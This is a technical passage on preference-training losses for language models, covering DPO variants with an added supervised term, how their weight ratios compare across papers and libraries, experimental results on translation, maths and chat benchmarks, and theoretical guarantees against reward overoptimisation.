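The first part is the preference loss, which is zero once the margin reaches δ. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, compares this to a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples already on the correct side of its boundary by a set distance. The second part is the supervised term, summed over tokens. In the original method, its target could also be a separate answer taken from the supervised training data.

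RRHF, from the same year, can rank more than two responses at once. For a single pair its loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log \pi(y_l)}{|y_l|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}\right) - \log \pi(y_w).$$

In RRHF, the preference part compares averages per token, while the supervised part is a sum over the whole response, so the supervised part is far larger for long responses. This fits how *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes RRHF, which is among methods that resemble supervised fine-tuning.

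Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for translation. They wanted to avoid the cost of running a second model, so they replaced DPO's reference model with a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability and cancels out:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y_w) - \beta \log \pi(y_l)\right) - \log \pi(y_w)$$

The supervised term is a sum over tokens, with its weight fixed at 1 rather than tuned, and β is 0.1. The term is derived from a constraint that keeps the model close to the preferred data.

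ORPO merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, again without a reference model. It works with $p(y) = \exp(\log \pi(y)/|y|)$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses:

$$L = -\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The supervised loss is an average over tokens. The coefficient λ multiplies the preference loss, so a larger λ makes the supervised loss relatively weaker, the reverse of what a larger α does.

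Iterative RPO keeps DPO intact, reference model included, and adds a supervised loss averaged over the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}.$$

In each round of training, the current model writes new answers, an automatic check sorts them into correct and incorrect, and the model trains on pairs with one answer from each group. The model from the previous round serves as the reference.

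The following table puts all five on the same scale. It assumes that both responses have 200 tokens and are about equally likely, that α is 1 where it appears, that β and λ are 0.1, and that the penalties in SLiC-HF and RRHF are active. For ORPO, it also assumes an average token probability of 0.5.

| Method | Reference model | Preference part | Supervised part | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
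| Iterative RPO, first step | yes | summed | averaged | 1.1 |
| SLiC-HF | no | summed | summed | 2 |
| ORPO | no | averaged | averaged | 11 |
| CPO | no | summed | summed | 21 |
| RRHF | no | averaged | summed | 201 |

Iterative RPO starts very close to plain DPO, which has a ratio of 1, and RRHF starts close to supervised fine-tuning, although both could accurately be described as "a preference loss plus a supervised loss with a weight of 1".

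### Why two values of α may not be comparable

For DPO with a supervised term, summing and averaging over tokens give these weight ratios at the start of training:

$$\text{summed:}\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{averaged:}\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\,|y_w|}.$$

With β at 0.1, α at 1 and 200 tokens, the ratio is 21 in the summed form and 1.1 in the averaged form.

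Searching over α does not fix this. Pang and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 with the averaged form, which for 200-token answers give starting ratios of 1.025, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2. In the summed form, even 0.25 would give a ratio of 6, so a search over the same four values would not test any of the same losses.

The conventions also treat response length differently. A summed term puts the same weight on the log-probability of every response, while an averaged term puts ten times as much weight on a 20-token response as on a 200-token one, giving starting ratios of 2 and 1.1 respectively. In a dataset that mixes one-line answers with essays, the averaged form protects the one-line answers much more.

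In the averaged example, the ratio is $1 + 0.05/c$, so it starts at 1.1 and rises during training as the sigmoid factor $c$ shrinks. It reaches 2 at $c = 0.05$, a reward margin of about 2.9, and 6 at $c = 0.01$, a margin of about 4.6. The supervised term therefore has little influence while a pair is still hard to separate, and more once the model separates it well. In the summed form, the ratio rises from 21 to 201 as $c$ falls to 0.05, so supervised learning dominates throughout.

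β matters as much as α. Halving β has the same effect on the starting ratio as doubling α, so a reported supervised weight means little without the β beside it.

### What training libraries compute

Most practitioners take the loss from a library, and the convention comes with it. NeMo RL, a library from the chip maker NVIDIA, makes the choice visible. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), the total loss is a weighted sum of a preference loss and an optional supervised loss on the chosen responses. One switch determines whether the supervised loss is a sum or an average over each response's tokens, and a separate switch does the same for the preference loss. With both weights at 1, β at 0.1 and two 200-token responses, the four combinations start at these ratios:

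| Preference loss | Supervised loss | Starting weight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| summed | averaged | 1.1 |
| summed | summed | 21 |
| averaged | averaged | 21 |
| averaged | summed | 4,001 |

Averaging both parts over the response length brings the ratio back to 21, because the length cancels. Users who average the preference loss usually raise β to compensate, which lowers the ratio again. Still, changing only the normalisation can turn a light correction into something close to supervised fine-tuning.

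Hugging Face's widely used TRL library appears to have changed which part of the loss its `rpo_alpha` setting weights. An older version of the *TRL documentation* says the setting combines the supervised loss on the chosen answers with a *weighted DPO loss*. Read literally, that puts the coefficient on the preference part, as in ORPO. A copy of TRL's changelog kept by Safety CLI, a software security service, records a later switch to the loss in the third version of the paper, and the published loss of Pang and colleagues has the coefficient on the supervised part. If the older description matches the older code, raising `rpo_alpha` weakened the supervised loss relative to the preference loss before the switch and strengthened it afterwards. The two forms are the same when `rpo_alpha` is 1.

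Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation (2026) no longer lists `rpo_alpha`. Users now choose which losses to combine and give each a weight. The supervised loss is one option and is off by default. If users add it without specifying weights, every loss gets a weight of 1, and the default β is 0.1. The documentation describes the supervised loss as the negative log-likelihood but does not specify whether the code sums or averages it, so the starting ratio for a 200-token pair could be 21 (summed) or 1.1 (averaged). The trainer logs the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, so users can see how the supervised loss affects each.

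Other libraries offer the same options. Swift has kept an `rpo_alpha` setting, which its documentation recommends for more stable training. Twinkle's documentation gives the supervised loss a weight of 1.0 in its CPO example, as in the original method, and sets the preference coefficient to 0.1 in its ORPO example. Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* lists DPO among the stable trainers and ORPO among the experimental ones in TRL, the largest of these libraries. This division reflects how much people use a method and how much work it takes to maintain.

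### Translation: the same loss with and without the term

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that had already had supervised training. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions, they collected a human reference translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA itself. They scored all three with two automatic quality models. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, so even the rejected translations were often good. They then trained a set of added parameters, about 0.1% of the model, for one pass through the data.

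Most of the paper compares CPO with DPO, which differ in both the reference model and the supervised term. An appendix separates the effects of these two differences by adding the supervised term, summed and with a weight of 1, to ordinary DPO. The scores below are averages over five languages from XCOMET, an automatic quality model that needs no reference translation.

| Training | Into English | From English |
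|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| Supervised, chosen translations only | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 89.05 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 |

Plain DPO made the model slightly worse. With the supervised term added, the same loss on the same pairs improved the model in both translation directions. The gains over plain DPO are 2.47 and 1.28 points. According to the calibration that Xu and colleagues cite, human judges would agree with a difference of 1.24 points about 80% of the time. Removing the reference model made little difference to translation into English and did no harm in the other direction, so the supervised term accounts for most of CPO's advantage over DPO.

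In translation from English, supervised training on the chosen translations and plain DPO each lowered the score, but combining them raised it. The push away from the rejected translations must therefore have mattered, even though it was comparatively small and one might expect little more than supervised fine-tuning at a starting ratio of 21. The quality of the rejected translations also mattered, because a model learns little from ones that are obviously broken. When the researchers replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones that had words deleted or swapped, CPO's score from English fell from 94.05 to 92.80, almost back to the starting model's.

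Xu and colleagues also used XCOMET to help choose the training pairs, so its scores are likely to favour models trained on them. They checked for this bias in several ways, including a blind test in which four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale of 0 to 6. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 for the CPO model. That test supports CPO as a whole but did not include DPO with the term. The paper also tests only one weight for the term, so its results don't show whether a ratio of 21 was a good choice or merely better than 1.

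### Mathematics: the Iterative RPO experiment

Pang and colleagues used the averaged form and a much lighter supervised term. Their main experiment starts from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned for conversation, and uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems with numerical answers.

For each of roughly 7,500 training problems, the model wrote 30 solutions with reasoning steps. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the answer key, regardless of its reasoning. The researchers added the human-written solution to the correct group so that every problem had at least one, and dropped problems with no incorrect solutions. They drew ten pairs per problem, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering. They tested the four values of α above and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and chose α = 1 and β = 0.1.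 They trained for at most 5,000 steps and used 1,000 held-out training problems to decide when to stop.

The first round permits a direct comparison, because plain DPO and supervised fine-tuning ran on the same data.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-chat) | 55.6% |
| DPO after supervised training on the chosen answers | 60.3% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised, human-written solutions | 63.5% |
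| Supervised, chosen answers only | 65.2% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% |
| The same, after supervised training on the chosen answers | 73.1% |

Adding the term improved the result by 11.3 percentage points over plain DPO. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which is common practice, did not replace the term here. Supervised training on the chosen answers reached 65.2%, but plain DPO from such a starting point ended at 60.3%, so it appears to have undone about half of the gain from supervised training. With the term in the loss, a preceding supervised stage made no difference.

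Later rounds brought accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, which suggests that new answers from an improved model help more than extra answers from the old one. All of these rounds included the term, and there is no four-round run of plain DPO to compare them with, so the evidence for the term itself comes from the first round.

### What the log-probabilities did

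Pang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions during training. Under plain DPO the chosen solutions became less likely, and the drop was largest when the model had just gone through supervised training on them. Adding the supervised loss to DPO made them more likely. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in every case.

Supervised training alone made the rejected solutions more likely too, even though the model never trained on them. They stayed almost as likely as the chosen ones. Gradient entanglement explains this, since two attempts by the same model at the same problem share their format, phrasing and often their first few steps.

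When the supervised data were the human-written solutions, the model's own correct solutions barely gained probability, and the gap between correct and incorrect ones was only slightly wider. Pang and colleagues suggest that supervised training lagged behind because its loss leaves out the rejected answers, so nothing holds their probability down. They note that the ORPO paper reported the same rise in the probability of rejected answers.

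DPO with the supervised term raised the likelihood of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones, which neither DPO nor the supervised loss did alone. A lightly weighted term makes this possible. In the worked example of the previous section, both responses moved in the intended direction only at weight ratios between 1.2 and 1.9. Those numbers were invented, but an averaged term, whose ratio starts near 1 and rises, is more likely than a summed one to spend much of training within such a range.

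The fall in the chosen solutions' likelihood cannot be the whole reason that plain DPO did badly and the added term helped. In the same paper, the researchers repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. On both, the chosen solutions' log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO. Yet on MATH plain DPO scored 12.4%, no better than the untrained model's 12.5%, while the version with the term reached 17.7% after one round.

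### Do the two losses simply add up?

A simpler explanation is that the model learns different useful things from the supervised loss and the preference loss, so training on both combines the gains. As a rough check using published numbers, the last column of the table below adds the separate gains from supervised training and from DPO to the starting score. The translation rows use the XCOMET scores given above, and the other rows use accuracies after one round.

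| Task | Start | Supervised only | DPO only | DPO with the term | If gains simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Translation into English | 86.74 | 88.40 | 86.58 | 89.05 | 88.24 |
| Translation from English | 92.76 | 92.54 | 92.25 | 93.53 | 92.03 |

On the three reasoning tasks, adding the separate gains from supervised training and DPO comes within two points of the actual combined result, and on ARC-Challenge it matches exactly. Supervised training alone gives most of the benefit on MATH, and DPO alone gives most of it on ARC-Challenge. Only translation from English clearly needs some interaction between the two losses, because each did harm by itself. These sums don't establish the mechanism, since accuracies need not add, and they don't explain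 why running the two stages one after the other failed on GSM8K. Still, a good part of the 11.3-point difference between 73.1% and 61.8% may come from ordinary learning from correct solutions rather than from repairing a defect in DPO.

The researchers tuned α for the combined loss, but they do not report a separate search over β, learning rate or training length for plain DPO, which might have done better with gentler settings. They did not try other ways of changing the weight ratio, such as weakening the push on the rejected response, so the experiment does not show whether the supervised term has a distinct benefit or is just one convenient way to change the ratio. They also did not compare the summed and averaged forms. Each accuracy comes from a single training run. This hardly matters for an 11-point gap, but it does matter for ARC-Challenge, where the term's advantage over plain DPO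 is two points on 1,172 questions, only slightly more than chance variation in the choice of questions could produce.

Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that almost all their chosen and rejected solutions came from the model being trained, which already assigned both fairly high probability. They leave open whether the term is necessary for text from other sources. The translation data, which mix human, GPT-4 and ALMA text, suggest that the term can also help with such text.

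### Open-ended instructions: a smaller effect

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the averaged term on general instruction following, which, unlike grade-school problems, often has no single right answer. Training again ran over several rounds with the model's own responses. A separate reward model ranked the responses, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results on standard benchmarks. The main comparison used Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model, and the researchers tuned the settings for each method.

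Adding the supervised term to DPO had only a marginal effect on performance. It clearly helped the researchers' own variant of DPO, which requires a larger margin on pairs where the reference model already favours the chosen response. Without the term, that variant made both responses less likely as training went on. Adding it largely stopped the decline, and the model scored better at any given response length. The researchers were mainly concerned with length because judges tend to favour long answers, and repeated rounds of DPO had made the answers longer and longer.

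Even without the supervised loss, their variant performed better as the probability of the chosen responses fell. This is consistent with likelihood displacement being benign, which is more plausible for open-ended instructions than for mathematics.

The weight may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues measured self-generated responses from a smaller Mistral model. The responses had an average log-probability of about −108 in total and −0.27 per token, which implies a length of roughly 400 tokens. At that length, a term averaged over tokens with a weight of 1 has an effective weight of only 0.0025. In the same measurements, chosen and rejected responses had a similarity score of 0.86 when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback's responses, which came from a variety of models.

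### Use in released models

Large developers began using the supervised term within months of these papers, and their weights again have to be converted before they can be compared. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a supervised weight of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, citing Pang and colleagues. Meta said it added the term to preserve the format of responses and keep the chosen ones from becoming less likely. For a 200-token response, that weight gives a starting ratio of 1.02 if the loss is averaged over tokens, as in Iterative RPO, or 5 if it is summed.

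NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, gives a search range of 0.00001 to 0.001 for the supervised weight. These weights are far smaller than Meta's 0.2, but the range for β was also very low, at 0.0003 to 0.003. If the supervised loss was a sum, the starting ratio could lie anywhere between 1.01 and 7.7, so the strongest setting in NVIDIA's range would have given a higher ratio than Meta's. NVIDIA added the loss partly for a reason that Pang and colleagues had left open, which was that the preference data did not come from the model in training and plain DPO was making good chosen responses less likely.

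A more recent recipe, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), gives the supervised loss the largest weight of all. It is designed for models that handle images as well as text, and InternVL3, an open model released in 2025, was trained with it after supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's documentation lists the weights as 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for a loss that scores each response separately as good or bad, and 1.0 for the supervised loss. Whether the supervised loss dominates again depends on whether the code divides it by the length of the response.

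## Theoretical arguments for the supervised loss

Developers give the supervised loss very different weights, so a theory would help explain why the loss works and how large its weight should be. Researchers have derived the loss both as a way to keep chosen responses likely and as protection against errors in the learned reward on responses the data do not cover. Only the second derivation comes with a guarantee about the quality of the trained model, and the weight in that guarantee shrinks as the dataset grows.

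### A constraint that keeps chosen responses likely

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, treat the term as a floor under the chosen responses. The model should minimise the DPO loss while their average log-probability stays at or above some level $c$:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{DPO}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right] \ge c$$

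The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right] + c\right)$$

The constant $c$ does not affect the gradient, so the loss reduces to DPO with a supervised term of weight α = λ.

The correspondence is exact in one direction, since a model that minimises the combined loss also has the lowest DPO loss of all models whose chosen responses are at least as likely on average as its own. In the constrained problem, the developer picks the floor $c$, which determines the multiplier. The multiplier is zero if DPO alone would keep the average above the floor, and otherwise just large enough to hold it there. With a fixed α, the floor depends on the data and the model, and the supervised term keeps pushing up the likelihood of the chosen responses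 even when it is already very high. The constraint also applies only to the average, not to each chosen response.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows one use for such a floor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to pick random integers from a given range, using preference pairs that favoured evenly spread groups of numbers over uneven ones. Without the supervised term, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range. Comparing two groups within the range gives no information about numbers outside it, whereas the supervised term raises the probability of valid numbers and so lowers that of everything else. With DPO, the term's weight was only 0.001 and β was 0.01, so the starting weight ratio was at most 1.2. The same researchers left the term out of DPO when they trained a model to write fiction, which fits the earlier point that displacement matters less when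 many answers are acceptable.

CPO's derivation uses a constraint on distance instead. Xu and colleagues imagine an ideal policy $\pi_w$ that produces responses exactly as the preferred data do. (A policy here is a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses.) They measure the trained model's distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from one distribution, of the log of the ratio between their probabilities under that distribution and under another. They require this divergence to stay small, set the multiplier to 1 without deriving that value, and write the divergence for each pair as

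$$\pi_w(y_w \mid x)\log \pi_w(y_w \mid x) - \pi_w(y_w \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

They then set $\pi_w(y_w \mid x)$ to 1. The first part vanishes and the second becomes the supervised loss.

This simplification treats each chosen response as the only one the ideal policy would give, which is false for translation, where a sentence has many good renderings. The supervised term does not depend on the simplification, because the full divergence equals a constant plus the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses from $\pi_w$. If the chosen responses are samples from $\pi_w$, the ordinary supervised loss estimates that average.

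The assumption is a bigger problem for their argument that CPO can drop the reference model. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, CPO's preference loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss with $\pi_w$ as the reference. But if the chosen response has probability one under $\pi_w$, the rejected response has probability zero. The constant contains the logarithm of that zero, so it is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the DPO loss. A similar bound with a finite constant does hold if $\pi_w$ gives the rejected response some probability and the chosen response at least as much.

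Both derivations explain what the term does, but they assume that the chosen responses should stay likely. That assumption needs a separate argument, because a model can improve while those responses become less likely.

### Training against an adversarial reward model

Liu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a different goal, a high true reward. They address overoptimisation, in which a model's score on a learned reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons can score responses unlike those in the data far too highly, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will move towards them.

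Their remedy is to judge each candidate policy by an unfavourable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_{\text{BT}}(r)\right\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the candidate policy π and $y'$ from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The last term, $L_{\text{BT}}$, measures how badly the reward $r$ fits the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and η sets the balance between the policy's reward and that fit. Where the comparisons constrain the reward, lowering it worsens the fit. Elsewhere the reward can drop without affecting the fit, so a policy gains nothing by shifting towards those responses. The objective needs the baseline because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

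Solving this problem directly would require finding the worst reward model for every possible policy. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the outer search is over reward models and the inner search finds the best policy for each one. The swap can change the answer, but a 1953 theorem by Ky Fan shows that it does not under conditions discussed below.

For a fixed reward, the best policy is the one already familiar from the derivation of DPO. Its expected reward, minus the KL penalty, is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ is the same normalising sum as before. This leaves a problem with only a minimum:

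$$\min_{r}\ \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\right] + L_{\text{BT}}(r)\right\}$$

The expression in square brackets is how much the best policy would gain over the baseline if $r$ were correct. If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, the one with the smaller gain therefore scores better under this objective.

The last step writes the reward in terms of its best policy, using the same formula as DPO. That formula contains its own $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, which cancels the one above, and the reference probability contributes only a constant. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, so the full objective is

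$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\right].$$

Liu and colleagues call this Regularised Preference Optimisation (RPO). If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the added term is the supervised loss, summed over tokens, with α = ηβ. The supervised loss therefore comes from subtracting the baseline's reward.

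### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that solves the problem above, and π any policy one would like to match. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota}{4\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

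$N$ is the number of preference pairs. All rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the set of candidate reward models includes the true one. The factor ι grows slowly with the size of that set and with the certainty required. The bound on how far the trained policy falls short of π shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. It is looser when π is far from the reference model or when the data cover π poorly.

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. Each candidate reward model has an average error when comparing responses from π with responses from the baseline, and a root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. $C$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across all candidates. If $C$ is large, a reward model can have a small error on the data and a large one on comparisons involving π. Because the bound contains $C^2$, offsetting a tenfold increase in a large $C$ would take about 10,000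 times as many pairs.

The theorem requires only partial coverage, meaning that $C$ is finite for the policy one wants to match, so the data need not cover every bad response the model might produce. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe this as the theoretical difference from plain DPO. They explain that unless the data cover the whole range of policies, a policy trained without some such protection can do much worse than policies the data cover well.

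The bound describes how errors scale but is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a particular model. If $R$ and $C$ are both 1, ι is 10 and there are 60,000 pairs, the first part of the bound is 0.69, while the worst possible shortfall is 1. Raising $R$ to 5 increases the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ from about 14 to about 22,000. An ι of 10 is also optimistic for a reward model with billions of parameters.

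### Why imitate the chosen responses?

According to Liu and colleagues, the data must at least cover the baseline, but the theorem does not require the baseline to be good. They use the chosen responses as the baseline in their experiments and mention the initial model's responses as an alternative. The distribution of rejected responses could also meet the coverage requirement, since every pair contains one.

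Imitating the rejected response would also work in the three-response example, where the data prefer a to b and don't include c. With η at 0.005 and β at 0.1, response a would still get virtually all the probability. The DPO loss controls the ratio between a and b, and imitating either of them keeps probability from moving to c. The guarantee therefore supports anchoring the model to some response that the data cover, but it doesn't show that this must be the preferred one. A good practical reason to use the preferred response, though not one that comes from the theorem, is that raising the probability of the rejected response in a real network would also raise the probability of similar text.

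Barla and colleagues object that developers often lack a suitable baseline, because they often train small models on responses from larger proprietary systems whose probabilities are not available, such as the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback. The objection is serious if the baseline is the initial model, which may write text quite unlike the data. It is weaker if the baseline is the chosen responses. RPO needs only samples from the baseline, and if both responses in a pair come independently from the same source, a response can be at most twice as common among the chosen ones as in that source. However, a policy that writes like GPT-4 may be far from a small reference model, which makes the KL term in the bound large.

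Their own method, PEPO, drops the imitation term. It trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability. For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee that also requires coverage only of the policy to be matched. Imitation is therefore only one way to make preference training cautious.

### How large the weight should be

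To obtain the bound, Liu and colleagues set

$$\eta = \frac{\sqrt{24}\,\iota}{(1+e^R)^2\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The weight of the supervised loss, $\alpha = \eta\beta$, shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so doubling the dataset should about halve it. Because $\beta$ shrinks too, the supervised term loses influence relative to DPO more slowly than $\alpha$ falls. The starting weight ratio is $1 + 2\eta$, which approaches 1 roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

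With the illustrative numbers above, η would be 0.014, β would be 0.004 and α would be 0.00006, for a starting ratio of 1.03. In CPO, α is 1 and β is 0.1, which corresponds to an η of 10, hundreds of times larger. Developers generally choose a fixed weight by trial and error or copy one from earlier work, rather than reducing it in proportion to the number of pairs.

The proof also gives a bound for other values of η and β, which shows what a fixed weight costs:

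$$\frac{(1+e^R)^4\,C^2\,\eta}{8} + \frac{3\iota^2}{\eta N} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

If η and β stay fixed, only the middle part of the bound shrinks as data accumulate, so the bound on the shortfall never approaches zero. If η is too small, the middle part becomes large, and at η = 0, which is plain DPO, the bound is infinite. The theory therefore supports giving the supervised term a small weight that decreases with more data. It does not support weights so large that training becomes close to supervised fine-tuning, although these can still work well for reasons outside the theory, such as what the model learns from good answers.

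### Conditions on the reward models

Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires the set of reward models to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the objective to be "convex-like" over it. Convex-like means that for any two reward models and any mixing proportion, the set contains a third whose objective value is no higher than the weighted average of theirs, and the same third model must work for every policy. Convex sets meet this condition because they contain every mixture of their members. Liu and colleagues give linear reward models as an example.

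The implicit rewards of a neural network with a fixed architecture need not form a convex set, because there may be no parameter setting that reproduces a mixture of two reward functions. Without convexity, the guarantee still applies to the original adversarial problem, but minimising the practical loss may solve a different problem. Barla and colleagues point out that χ²PO, a DPO variant with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, has a comparable guarantee that covers non-convex sets. That guarantee instead assumes that the reference model generated the data.

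The theorem also assumes that training finds the best solution and that rewards stay within a fixed range. Gradient descent on a language model ensures neither, and the ordinary DPO loss can keep increasing the reward margin without limit.

There is also some doubt about how much this kind of caution matters in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that SimPO performs well on fixed datasets with no reference model and no explicit protection against uncertain rewards, and reports a failed attempt to reproduce χ²PO's results. These findings are consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for good performance, but they suggest that those conditions are not necessary.

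### Does β change only the size of the step?

DPO already contains a KL penalty, weighted by β. Liu and colleagues argue that increasing β cannot replace the supervised term, because β changes only the scale of the gradient, while the supervised term also changes its direction. This is correct for a single pair, because the DPO step is always a multiple of $g_w - g_l$.

β also changes the relative weight of the pairs in a batch. Suppose the trained model has widened one pair's log-probability margin by 30 compared with the reference model and left another pair's unchanged. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid factors are 0.047 and 0.5, so the unchanged pair has over ten times the weight. With β at 0.01, the factors are 0.43 and 0.5, and the two pairs count almost equally. Changing β therefore changes the direction of the combined step, unless the two pairs' gradients are parallel. At the very start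 of training, every factor is 0.5, so β only scales the gradient.

A narrower version of the claim holds for every value of β. DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses within each pair equal weight, and adding a supervised term makes those weights unequal.

### Experiments with Zephyr models

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by following the recipes of two released chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma. For the beta version, they started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and trained it on UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. For the gemma version, they started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. With each recipe, they trained one model with DPO and one with RPO, keeping the other settings the same.

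Both runs used η = 0.005, but the actual weight of the supervised loss is uncertain. The list of settings gives "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05, which are probably the values of β. If the code multiplied η by β, as in the formula, the starting ratio was 1.01 in both runs. If it used 0.005 directly as α, the ratios were 2 for beta and 1.2 for gemma. During training, the chosen responses had clearly higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO, which the larger ratios would explain more easily.

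The table shows results on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of wins against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for response length.

| Model and benchmark | Reference model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Beta, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
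| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better than DPO in every evaluation, but DPO alone accounted for most of the improvement over the reference model. In direct comparisons on held-out prompts from the training datasets, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time for beta and 54% for gemma. With 150 examples in each comparison, the standard error is about four points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. Other details of training can matter more than the supervised term. The released Zephyr-beta, also trained with DPO, scored 13.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, eight points below the researchers' own DPO model.

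Liu and colleagues also extend their bound to new kinds of prompts, provided the training prompts cover them well. To check this, they plotted numerical representations of the benchmark and training prompts and found that the two sets overlapped. The plots show only two directions out of 1,536, so they are weak evidence of coverage.

An appendix reports tests of the Gemma version on mathematics, reasoning and coding. Here the supervised loss is averaged over tokens, rather than summed as in the theory, and has a weight of 0.2. The models answered without worked examples or written reasoning steps. MBPP consists of short Python programming problems and has a stricter version called MBPP Plus.

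| Benchmark | Reference model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC, easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC, challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The largest gain over DPO, 4.6 points, is on GSM8K, where Pang and colleagues also found a large benefit. The term made essentially no difference on ARC's challenge questions or the standard MBPP problems. The settings again list an "eta", here 0.5. If this is β, the weight ratio for a 200-token response starts at only 1.004 and would reach 1.2 once the sigmoid factor had fallen to 0.01.

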